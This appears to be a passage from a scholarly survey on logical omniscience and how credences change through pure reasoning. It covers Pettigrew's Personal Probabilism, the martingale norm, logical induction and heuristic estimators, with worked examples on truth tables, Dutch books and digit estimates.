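Garber made room for logical learning by giving the agent credences in propositions such as "H entails E". Ian Hacking had already proposed a more general solution in 1967, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. Hacking considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To obey the probability axioms, she would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposes judging her credences only against the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. Until she computes the digit, all ten values are open to her, although nine are logically impossible.

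### Coherence before the thinking is finished

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds a set of norms on this idea. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments both assume that it is irrational to choose one option when another is better in every possible case. Pettigrew takes these cases to be the worlds that are personally possible for the agent, meaning those she has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. If only the actual world counted, anyone who lost a bet would have been irrational to make it. Counting only the logically possible worlds has a milder version of the same fault, because people would be irrational for missing consequences they could not yet see.

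Suppose a person has credence 0.3 in A and 0.2 in C, where C is the claim "A or B", but she hasn't noticed that A entails C. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if A is true for 30 cents, and buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if C is true for 20 cents. If she had noticed the entailment, she would lose at least 10 cents in every case she still considered possible. But she leaves open a case in which A is true and C is false, where she would win 90 cents, so the bets are not a sure loss given the possibilities she leaves open. The accuracy argument leads to the same result. Changing both credences to 0.25 would reduce her total squared error in every case except that one.

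The resulting norm, Personal Probabilism, requires her credences to be a weighted average of the assignments of truth values that she leaves open. As she learns more logic, she rules out more assignments and the norm becomes more demanding. If she knows nothing about how A, B and C are related, all eight assignments are open and she may have any credences between 0 and 1. Learning that C is "A or B" rules out four of them. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B cannot both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum.

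### A truth table, row by row

One of Pettigrew's examples is a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables. She has to determine the status of Peirce's law,

((p → q) → p) → p.

A formula "p → q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. Peirce's law is a tautology, meaning it is true whatever the truth values of p and q. Pettigrew thinks the student is surely not irrational if she is unsure of this at first and becomes more confident with each row of the truth table she completes.

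Pettigrew gives no figures, but a simple example shows how this can work. Suppose the student has credence 0.6 that the formula is a tautology. For each of the four rows, she has credence 0.1 that the formula is false in that row only. Four of these five possibilities are logically impossible, but she cannot tell that yet.

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | Whole formula | Her credence beforehand that this row is false | Her credence afterwards in "tautology" |
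|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | 0.100 | 0.667 |
| T | F | F | T | T | 0.111 | 0.750 |
| F | T | T | F | T | 0.125 | 0.857 |
| F | F | T | F | T | 0.143 | 1 |

Each T rules out one possibility, and she scales up her credences in the others. Before the first row, her expected later credence is 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, which equals her present credence. The two are also equal before every other row. Her teacher could predict all four rises in her credence, though she couldn't predict them herself.

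Her credence in the formula itself is higher than her credence that it is a tautology, because a formula that is false in one row is still true in the other three. If she considers the four combinations of truth values equally likely, her credence in the formula starts at 0.9.

In this example the student can state every possible result in advance, so she can conditionalize on the one she reaches. Pettigrew also covers thinking that rules out possibilities without establishing any proposition the thinker already had a credence in. Suppose a person has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She has no credence in "A and B", but is about to find out whether it is true. If it is, she plans to move to credence 1 in all three claims. If not, she plans to move to 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B".

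This plan is coherent because a single set of weights can produce all nine numbers: 2/12 for the case where both are true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. Pettigrew's norm of Superconditionalization requires that such weights exist. Anyone whose plan violates it is open to a Dutch book across all her personal possibilities, and some other combination of present and planned credences would be more accurate in every one of them.

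### When the martingale norm follows

The account yields the martingale norm under four conditions:

1. Before she starts, the agent can list the possible outcomes E₁, …, Eₙ of her thinking, and she has a credence in each.
2. She is certain that no two of them will occur together.
3. She is certain that one of them will occur.
4. She is certain that she will conditionalize on whichever outcome occurs.

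The norm still follows from the law of total probability, but the credences now range over the worlds the reasoner has not ruled out. Before the student wondering whether 1,001 is prime divides it by 7, she leaves open worlds in which 7 does not divide 1,001, so her conditional credence of 0.633 no longer involves dividing zero by zero. She still needs enough logic to recognise "A and Eᵢ" as a conjunction, because Personal Probabilism does not require additivity of someone who hasn't noticed how the claims are related.

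When she has no credences in the outcomes, Superconditionalization makes the slightly weaker demand that her present credence be some weighted average of the credences she plans to adopt. In the example above, her credence of 1/4 in A equals 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10. But 1/6 is only a weight that makes the equation true, and she need not have an expected future credence to compare with her present one. She would still violate the rule if she had credence 0.6 in a claim and planned to end at either 0.7 or 0.8.

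The third condition is easy to overlook, because a fruitless search is also an outcome and belongs on the list.

### When ignorance of logic is a fault

Hacking's approach may seem to excuse people who never reason at all. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, press this objection with the help of Ellery Eells, who complained that a person would count as rational as long as she was unaware of her own incoherence. Pettigrew's answer, which Hacking anticipated, extends I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence to thinking that has a cost. A person should think a question through if

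(expected value of deciding after thinking) − (expected value of deciding now) > cost of thinking.

Suppose the student will get ten marks for saying correctly whether Peirce's law is a tautology, and none for a wrong answer. With a credence of 0.6, she expects six marks if she guesses now, and she is sure of ten if she completes the table. Completing the table is therefore worth four extra marks, and each row happens to add one. She should guess if the same time would earn her five marks on another question, but she is at fault for guessing if it would earn her only two.

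This test makes the standard depend on the person. Pettigrew has taught De Morgan's laws and worked through their derivation many times, so he can check them with almost no effort and would be irrational to doubt them. A beginner might reasonably remain unsure. The test would require an agent who could reason instantly and effortlessly to be logically omniscient, but not to know every empirical fact, because gathering evidence would still take her some effort.

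Applying the test one step at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the student starts with credence 0.2 that the formula is a tautology and, for each of the four rows, credence 0.2 that it fails in that row alone. If she answers "not a tautology" now, she expects eight marks. Checking up to three rows would leave that figure unchanged, because no result would give her a reason to prefer the other answer. Checking all four would raise it to ten. If she asks of each row whether it alone is worth checking, she will never begin, so she has to assess the value of the whole course of thought.

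A more serious difficulty is that the test uses her present credences. If she is wrongly certain that Peirce's law fails in the third row, she expects to gain nothing by checking. Personal Probabilism permits this certainty, because it lets her give zero weight to possibilities she hasn't ruled out. A dogmatic person can therefore pass Pettigrew's test without thinking, though a doubtful person would fail it.

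Pettigrew offers an accuracy-based version of the theorem for beliefs that affect no decision. Applying it requires deciding how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth.

### Mistakes and unforeseen ideas

In Pettigrew's framework, learning only removes possibilities, so someone who reasons badly can rule out the truth. If the student misreads the third row and writes F, her credence that the formula is a tautology falls to 0, and conditionalization can never raise it again.

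As with slips in division, she should conditionalize on what she wrote. If she gets one row in fifty wrong, a single F in the third row should lower her credence only to 0.11, which gives her good reason to check that row. Four Ts should raise it to 0.987, not to 1. But then her truth table has not ruled anything out. Pettigrew tentatively suggests that a person rules out a world when a reliable process of thought excludes it, and a reliable process can still go wrong on a particular occasion. So either a fallible student must be certain of her result or, more plausibly, reasoning rules out very little and Personal Probabilism requires very little.

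This account has more difficulty with ideas an agent could not have listed. Pettigrew notes that when someone first considers a new proposition, her set of personal possibilities grows, because the proposition may be true or false in each of the old ones. The updating rules apply only when the set shrinks.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for growing awareness, known as reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between her credences in the old ones should stay the same. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who claimed to be working late, entering his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests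 that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. This would explain what he saw, so he now has reason to think an affair less likely relative to friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would require the ratio between those credences to stay the same.

If he had thought of the party himself, the change would have come from pure deliberation. It would not necessarily have violated the martingale norm, which concerns only the changes he expected. Steele and Stefánsson's objection therefore doesn't refute the norm, but it shows how little the norm covers. A person's expected changes can balance across all the outcomes she has listed, and she may still change her mind sharply when she thinks of another. A catch-all entry for ideas she has not yet had, like the one for unknown theories, helps only as far as she can estimate how likely such an idea is and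 how much it would change her credence.

### Dogramaci's charge of emptiness

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that a theory that doesn't require logical omniscience may be impossible to violate. The main target is Robbie Williams, who judges a person's credences against the worlds that, for her, might be actual. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in rain tomorrow, 1/2 in snow, and 3/4 in "rain or snow". These credences are incoherent if she has ruled out having both. But one can always describe her as leaving open a day with both, which makes her credences coherent. Dogramaci thinks such a description will always be more accurate than calling her irrational, because it has no drawbacks.

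Pettigrew replies that ruling out a world and adopting a credence are separate processes, so one can happen without the other. For example, Pettigrew has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so a lapse that left Pettigrew with credence 0.5 in this implication would violate the norm. The reply is convincing when something besides a person's credences, such as a completed truth table, might show what she has ruled out. It is weaker when she has only thought about a question, because her confidence may then be the only sign of what she has ruled out.

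Dogramaci prefers rules for reasoning that build on what a person is in a position to know. If a person is considering p, along with evidence that puts her in a position to know p, she must adopt credence 1 in p on the basis of that evidence. If she is in a position to know that p is true only if q is, and her credence in q is lower than her credence in p, she must raise her credence in q or lower her credence in p. Following Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences, Dogramaci applies these rules only to questions that the person considers or ought to consider.

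The rules concern the basis of a change as well as its result. A student who completed the truth table but became certain of Peirce's law because she liked its shape would break them, even though she ended with the right credence. The rules are less strict about the size of a change. Suppose she has credence 0.7 in p, 0.5 in q and 0.4 in both. If she discovers that p is not true without q, conditionalization lowers her credence in p to 0.57 and raises her credence in q to 0.71. Dogramaci's rule also allows her to keep her credence in p at 0.7 and raise her credence in q to 0.7. If she plans to do that, and to keep her credence in q at 0.5 if she discovers nothing, she follows the rule but expects her credence in q to rise. These rules therefore do not imply the martingale norm.

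### Reasoning in steps and in fragments

A rule that requires people to respect all obvious entailments at once also requires them to respect entailments that are hard to prove. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If a person's credence may not drop at any step, it may not drop between A₁ and Aₙ either, even if proving Aₙ from A₁ is long and difficult.

Skipper and Bjerring avoid this problem by applying the requirement to what a person can reach by thinking. They represent her resources by n, the number of inferences she can make. If she can derive B from A in n steps, some course of reasoning within her reach will make her credence in B at least as high as her present credence in A. If she can prove a tautology in n steps, she can become certain of it. Her possibilities are worlds in which any collection of sentences may be true, even a contradictory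 one. Reasoning adds to each world some of the sentences that follow from those already there.

Because the worlds gain sentences but never lose any, and their probabilities stay fixed, no unconditional credence in this model can fall. Suppose the student has credence 0.54 that 1,001 is prime, and then divides by 7. Given suitable rules for arithmetic, her credence in "1,001 is not prime" can rise to 1, but her credence in "1,001 is prime" remains 0.54. If she thinks reasoning may raise a credence, she must expect that credence to rise on average, which violates the martingale norm. Adding a rule that discards worlds with an open contradiction would let credences fall. Skipper and Bjerring also decline to say which of the available inferences a person ought to make, so their model describes the changes that thinking can produce without requiring any of them.

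Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, instead divide a person's state of mind into fragments. Two people are trying to complete a six-letter word ending in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. Elga and Rayo represent each person with a table. Each row lists a condition, such as doing the crossword with "dreamt" in mind, and the person's coherent credences under that condition. The person who is stuck has the answer in some rows, but not in the row whose credences guide her while she works on the word.

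For logical thought, they propose that attending to certain sentences makes the obvious facts about them available, and that every row then conditionalizes on those facts. Their example is a bet that costs Watson £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & not-W) or S) & (not-(W & S) & ((S & W) or W)).

The first half reduces to S. The second half implies that W is true and that S and W are not both true, so S must be false. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, which Watson discovers by considering its parts one at a time. If his initial credence in the sentence is 0.2, he expects to gain £15 by accepting immediately. Working out whether the sentence is true before deciding would raise his expected gain to £19, so the thinking is worth up to £4 to him. Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to think about next as a decision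 like any other. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, since working out whether to deliberate is itself deliberation, and that at some point a person just has to begin.

The martingale norm can hold within a single row, provided that the row includes credences about what attention will reveal. It need not hold when a person moves between rows. If "dreamt" suddenly comes to mind, the solver's credence that some English word fits may jump from 0.1 to nearly 1, because she now uses the credences in a different row. The model does not require the first row's expectations to match the second row's credences. Recall, which is part of pure deliberation, can therefore change a credence without the balance between expected increases and decreases that conditionalization ensures.

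Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that either impossible worlds or fragments describe the typical failure. For example, a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. He already knows how every piece can move, so it's hard to say which impossible situation he had thought possible. His knowledge isn't simply divided into separate compartments either, since he can combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight. Schwarz thinks the difficulty lies in retrieving information in a usable form, and leaves open whether any simple general theory can describe this.

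### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, keeps the original axioms as a standard of ideal rationality, but allows that ordinary standards make room for human limits. Smithies argues that someone may still be perfectly rational if a demon gives her misleading experiences and she forms false beliefs about her surroundings, but not if contradictions seem true to her. Smithies concludes that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world.

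In a similar argument, David Christensen describes Kelly, who believes that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Her failure is plainly irrational, and Christensen sees logical omniscience as the result of removing all such failures. Dogramaci replies that Kelly must draw the conclusion because her own safety ought to interest her, whereas she has no similar duty to work out every theorem. His reply explains the example without requiring omniscience, but it does not show that a person who knew every theorem would be less rational.

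On Smithies's view, an ideal agent would never change her credence in a logical claim by thinking, because she would have the right credence from the start. The student's rise from 0.6 to 1 corrects a defect, and the four steps in between all depart from the ideal. The martingale norm holds only trivially for the ideal agent. For the student, the ideal determines what her final credence should be but provides no way to compare her intermediate credences.

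Philosophers disagree even about what credence the student should end with. Suppose that after writing four Ts, she remembers that she gets one row in fifty wrong. Allowing for this would lower her credence to 0.987, but the ideal is still 1. Smithies holds that the logical truth itself justifies certainty, and that evidence of one's own fallibility cannot weaken this justification, though it may prevent a person from using it. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that refusing to revise in response to such evidence would be dogmatic, even for an agent who never makes mistakes. Skipper's position fits the student better, since she cannot tell from the four Ts alone whether she made a mistake this time.

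## Logical induction and heuristic estimators

Pettigrew's norms allow for unfinished thinking by judging an agent against the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. Another approach is to limit the bookmaker. Ellery Eells noted that under the classical Dutch book test, a bookmaker can exploit an agent just by knowing a logical fact that she doesn't. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book, but an agent fails their test only if a bookmaker with limited computation could inflict unlimited losses on her.

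### A market in unproved sentences

The reasoner in this model is a computer program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language and revises the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.54 works like a credence of 0.54. The program has to buy and sell at its own prices.

A logical inductor learns logical facts from a deductive process, which is a growing list of proved sentences. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Changes in the inductor's prices are pure deliberation if it runs its own theorem prover, but partly a response to observation if the list comes from mathematicians. The theorems below hold in both cases.

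Traders, which are also programs, play the role of bookmakers. Each day a trader produces a strategy that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. The trader must run in polynomial time, meaning its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is still possible given the list of theorems and the simplest rules of logic, such as that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. They do this because many of the sentences traded remain unproved, so their truth values can't be looked up. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

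Suppose the program prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the sentence joins the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most $4.50 before then. From day 10, every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit from claims that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are together worth at least $10.

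A program is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. On day n, it combines the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, limiting how much each can lose. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. These daily gains add up to less than a dollar, so the combined trader never exploits the market. Since the combined trader could exploit the market if any single trader could, no single trader can exploit it either.

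A logical inductor can assign high prices to theorems long before they are proved. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof does not appear until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

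### What an inductor expects of its later prices

Sentences of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the inductor itself, so the inductor sets prices on claims about its own later prices. It can also use its prices to form expectations. On day 10, for example, its expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for "the quantity is above 0", "above 0.1" and so on up to "above 0.9".

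Write Pₙ for the prices on day n and Eₙ for the expectations. Let m be a later day that depends on n, such as 2n, and let A₁, A₂, … be sentences that a quick program can write down. The theorem of no expected net update is

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(Aₙ)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the martingale norm in the limit. It follows from a theorem on expected future expectations, which covers any series of quantities Xₙ between 0 and 1:

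Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

The two-ticket book against anyone who violates the martingale norm shows roughly why an inductor must obey it. If the inductor's price for Aₙ were repeatedly 10 cents below the price it expected to set on day m, a trader could use that book to make 10 cents each time. The trader could do this forever at limited risk by waiting for each round to finish before starting the next.

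The martingale norm alone does not exclude the overreactor, who has credence 0.5 in A and expects to end at 0.9 or 0.1, though her thinking justifies only 0.6 or 0.4. A third theorem excludes anyone like her. Let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the prices up to day m. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ).

Let X be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weight be 1 if the overreactor ends at 0.9 and 0 if she ends at 0.1. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A logical inductor cannot keep making errors of this kind.

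The self-trust theorem follows the same pattern. Very roughly, it is

Eₙ(Aₙ | Pₘ(Aₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". On the supposition that its later price for a sentence will be above 0.95, an inductor's present price should be at least about 0.95, even if it now considers the sentence unlikely. Dorst's principle of Trust has the same form, but concerns what the evidence supports instead of a later credence.

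### Sentences about one's own credence

The rough version of self-trust is false if taken literally. Let A be the sentence "On day m, the price of this sentence will be below 0.5." Logicians can construct such sentences in arithmetic by the method Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem. If the price on day m is below 0.5, A is true and its shares are worth $1; otherwise A is false and they are worth nothing.

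If a trader bought A at any price below 0.5 and sold it at 0.5 or above, no price would balance trade. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders receive prices only to a limited precision.

With this restriction, an inductor's price for such a sentence on the day it refers to approaches 0.5, or 0.8 if the sentence mentions 0.8 instead. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim" at ten tomorrow morning. Becoming sure that the claim is true would give you a reason to doubt it, and becoming sure that it is false would give you a reason to believe it. You therefore end up so close to 80% that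 you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

These sentences are counterexamples to reflection that don't involve drugs, forgetting or bad reasoning. An agent who understands A should now be certain that A is true on the supposition that her later credence in A will be 0.4, and certain that A is false on the supposition that it will be 0.7. Reflection instead requires these conditional credences to be 0.4 and 0.7. The martingale norm still holds. If she thinks she is equally likely to end slightly below 0.5 or slightly above it, her present credence and her expected later credence are both about 0.5.

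To state self-trust correctly, Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a soft threshold. This is a weight S that is 0 up to p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small width. The theorem is then

Eₙ(Aₙ × S) ≳ p × Eₙ(S),

where Aₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

The liar-like sentence shows why the soft threshold matters. Let p be 0.5, and suppose the later price will be either 0.499999 or 0.500001, with equal probability. With a sharp threshold, the weight is 0 at the lower price and 1 at the higher price. A is false whenever the weight is 1, so the left side is 0, but the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a soft threshold of width 0.01, the weight at the higher price is only 0.0001, and the right side falls to 0.000025. The theorem allows an error that small because the error vanishes in the limit. For a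 threshold clearly below the price, such as p = 0.48, the weight is 1 in both cases, and the theorem correctly requires a credence of at least 0.48.

The failure therefore arises only in exact comparisons between a credence and a sentence about that credence. It gives an agent no reason to distrust her later opinion about, for example, whether 1,001 is prime.

### Why the theorems do not judge a single day

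A logical inductor can have absurd prices for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing its prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, it could price every sentence at 0 on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2", and recover on day 24. It could even predict on day 22 that nearly all its prices would fall the next day, and still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

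No general method can set a deadline after which such lapses count as faults. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence, the days by which its price would rise above 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and stay there, if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. But no program can do this for a theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic.

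The original two-ticket book shows that an agent who violates the norm once will lose money once. An inductor, by contrast, may suffer any finite number of such losses, as long as no trader can make them add up without limit. The limit theorems therefore show that a reasoner with limited computation can learn to obey the norm, but not whether a particular change of credence was reasonable. Judging that still requires an argument about the agent's credences at the time.

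### Drift that is cheap to detect

The criterion does give a principled answer to the harder question of how predictable an agent's changes of mind may be to someone else. On this view, drift is a fault only if detecting it takes little computation. A sufficiently powerful observer can calculate the truth and predict nearly every change. For example, an inductor that cannot find a pattern in the remote digits of pi will price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents until it can calculate the digit, and then the price will go to $0 or $1. An observer with a much faster computer would know which in advance, but the inductor has made no mistake.

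This refines the earlier case of the teacher who chose 1,001 because it is a multiple of 7. If the teacher keeps setting multiples of 7, the student can easily find the pattern and should start with a lower credence. If the choice depended on something that only an enormous calculation could reveal, the student would have no reason to change her starting credence.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how an average can mislead an observer. They describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in a group is equivalent to the claim that a particular remote digit of pi is even, so ten groups contain over a billion sentences but only ten independent questions. A reasoner who cannot calculate these digits should give each sentence credence 0.5. The latest group always contains at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far. If its digit turns out to be even, all of those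 sentences are true, and an observer who treats them as separate questions will find a large upward drift in credence.

One difficulty for this standard is that a pattern can take little computation to use but a great deal to find. Suppose a teacher scrambles an endless series of messages with a code whose secret key can be worked out from published numbers, but only by an enormous calculation. Whether a given message begins with a vowel is then a logical question. A trader's program can contain any fixed number, so one of the polynomial-time traders contains the key and can unscramble every message quickly. An inductor must eventually do as well as that trader, but a student who has just received the first message is surely not at fault for doing worse.

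The choice of polynomial time is also a convenience, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. Allowing only faster traders would produce a cruder inductor that needs less computation. But a careless reasoner could then excuse almost any bias by setting the limit low enough. A fairer limit would depend on the effort she already makes. If she spends an hour on each question, she can spare a few minutes to check whether her past changes in credence usually went in the same direction.

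### Estimates that take arguments one at a time

An inductor learns which patterns to trust from their track record. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what estimate a given set of arguments supports, which doesn't depend on a track record. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm, G, that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate, G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it does not look for arguments of its own, but the arguments it is given may fall short of proof.

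Their main example is the sum of the sixth decimals of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With nothing else to go on, each digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, so the expected value of each decimal is 4.5 and the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first argument is a proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, which makes its sixth decimal 5. The estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth decimal of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Continuing in this way gives:

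| Roots calculated | Sum of known digits | Estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 9 | 90 |
| √101 to √103 | 10 | 86.5 |
| √101 to √104 | 19 | 91 |
| √101 to √110 | 37 | 82 |
| √101 to √120 | 78 | 78 |

The estimate falls by 12 overall, which is not evidence of bias. The expected change before each calculation was zero, and the standard deviation of the sum of 20 random digits is about 13, so a fall of this size is ordinary.

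Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to be unable to predict its own errors. Their first formal version of this idea is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, G's estimate after considering both √101 and √102 is 90. When G has considered only √101, its estimate of that later estimate should be 90.5, which is its current estimate of the sum. The later estimate is the output of a computation, so it is uncertain for G in the same way the digits are. This is the martingale norm for an estimator, and it applies to every problem, not only in the limit.

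The second version, error orthogonality, also requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates. For any expressions X and Y, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains in G's estimate of Y after all the arguments in Π. The second is G's estimate of X from some of those arguments. If the two were correlated, G could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X.

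Suppose G calculated the sixth decimal of √101 but still estimated the sum at 90. Its errors would then be positive on average when that digit was high and negative when it was low. To someone who didn't know the digit, the expected product of the error and the digit would be 8.25, the variance of a random digit. Error orthogonality rules this out because Π₁ must be part of Π, so G must also use any argument it uses for the digit when it estimates the sum.

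The overreactor shows how the two conditions differ. Her average error is zero, so she satisfies the counterpart of iterated estimation. But the expected product of her error and her later credence is

0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.1 = −0.12.

Her own later credence predicts her error, so she violates the counterpart of error orthogonality.

Neither condition deals with cherry-picked arguments. If someone gives G only the proofs for √104, √110, √114 and √116, whose sixth decimals are 9, 8, 8 and 9, the estimate rises to 34 + 16 × 4.5 = 106. Every proof is sound, but the true total is 78. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for sums in which an argument covers only the positive terms, and leave open whether the estimator should detect the selection. A person avoids this problem if they choose which root to calculate before seeing the digit, but not if they calculate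 all twenty and remember only the high digits.

### Two difficulties and a move to averages

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why these conditions offer limited help in finding a good estimator. The first is that an estimator might satisfy them by fiat. Whenever it had to estimate G(Y | Π) from the smaller set Π′, it could recognise the form of the question and return G(Y | Π′). It would then satisfy iterated estimation however badly it handled everything else. They leave open whether this would still work if the estimator also had to meet their other requirements, such as respecting proofs.

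People can use the same trick. A person asked what she expects to think tomorrow can always repeat what she thinks today. This satisfies the martingale norm but does not make her changes of mind less predictable. The trick does not work for an inductor, because traders bet on its actual later prices. If these usually rise, a trader can profit by buying now and selling later, whatever the inductor predicted.

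The second difficulty is that self-estimates are unwieldy. Even the simplest equation that follows from the conditions contains the estimator's own code in the expression to estimate. Someone designing an estimator would prefer conditions that fix its output on simple problems, but she can learn little from the current conditions until she has the code.

For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues try replacing the estimator's view of its own errors with an average over a distribution of problems, D. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

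average over D of (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X = 0.

If X is always 1, the condition requires the errors to average zero. If X is the estimate, the errors must be uncorrelated with the estimate. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator that meets this requirement self-accurate. In general, the condition means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate cannot reduce its average squared error. For example, the problems might have the form 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b has an average error of zero and is self-accurate, but it is not accurate with respect to a because it leaves out 2a.

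Linear regression produces estimates with the required property, and the Martingale Score is also a regression slope, that of credence change on starting credence. Merging two overlapping arguments is difficult for an estimator because it requires knowing how far they overlap. Learning that a number is not divisible by 3 raises the chance that it is prime by a factor of 3/2. Learning only that it is not divisible by 9 raises the chance by a factor of 9/8. Someone who learns both should still use 3/2, not the product, because the first fact implies the second.

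Christiano and colleagues study this problem for the expected product of n jointly normal random variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. For four variables, it is

c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃,

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. For 20 variables there are already 654,729,075 terms. An argument might calculate the total of some of these terms, and a second argument the total of others.

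Suppose that for four variables, the first argument gives the sum of the first two of three covariances, and the second gives the sum of the last two. Adding these sums would count the middle covariance twice. Across problems where the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best linear merge adds two thirds of each sum. If the arguments shared no covariance, the best merge would add the full sums. The right weights therefore depend on how many covariances the arguments share.

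In larger problems, a short formula can cover exponentially many terms, too many to list and compare. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the terms two such formulas share is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. The proof covers only linear merges, in which the estimator adds a multiple of one total to a multiple of the other. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that more complicated merges do not avoid the difficulty. They also give a sampling method that finds an approximately accurate merge, but it can take exponential time when two arguments are nearly the same.

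Accuracy has other faults as a standard. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, one chooses one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for every possible choice. Christiano and colleagues use regression to merge three simple estimates of the permanent. For a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the merged estimate is slightly below zero, though a table with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. A more natural way to combine the three estimates avoids the negative result but is not accurate in their sense.

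Christiano and colleagues' main objection is that the choice of D is arbitrary. An estimate of the chance that a number is prime may have zero average error over all four-digit numbers but a large average error over those divisible by 7. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and say they have no formal condition that they find satisfactory.

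### What each model asks of a real reasoner

The models differ in which predictors of its own errors a reasoner has to withstand, and in how much computation that takes.

| Requirement | Predictors that must fail | Where it applies | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Every polynomial-time trader that sees the prices | In the limit | Computable, but with no computable deadline |
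| Iterated estimation and error orthogonality | The estimator's own estimates from its arguments | Every problem | An open question in 2024 |
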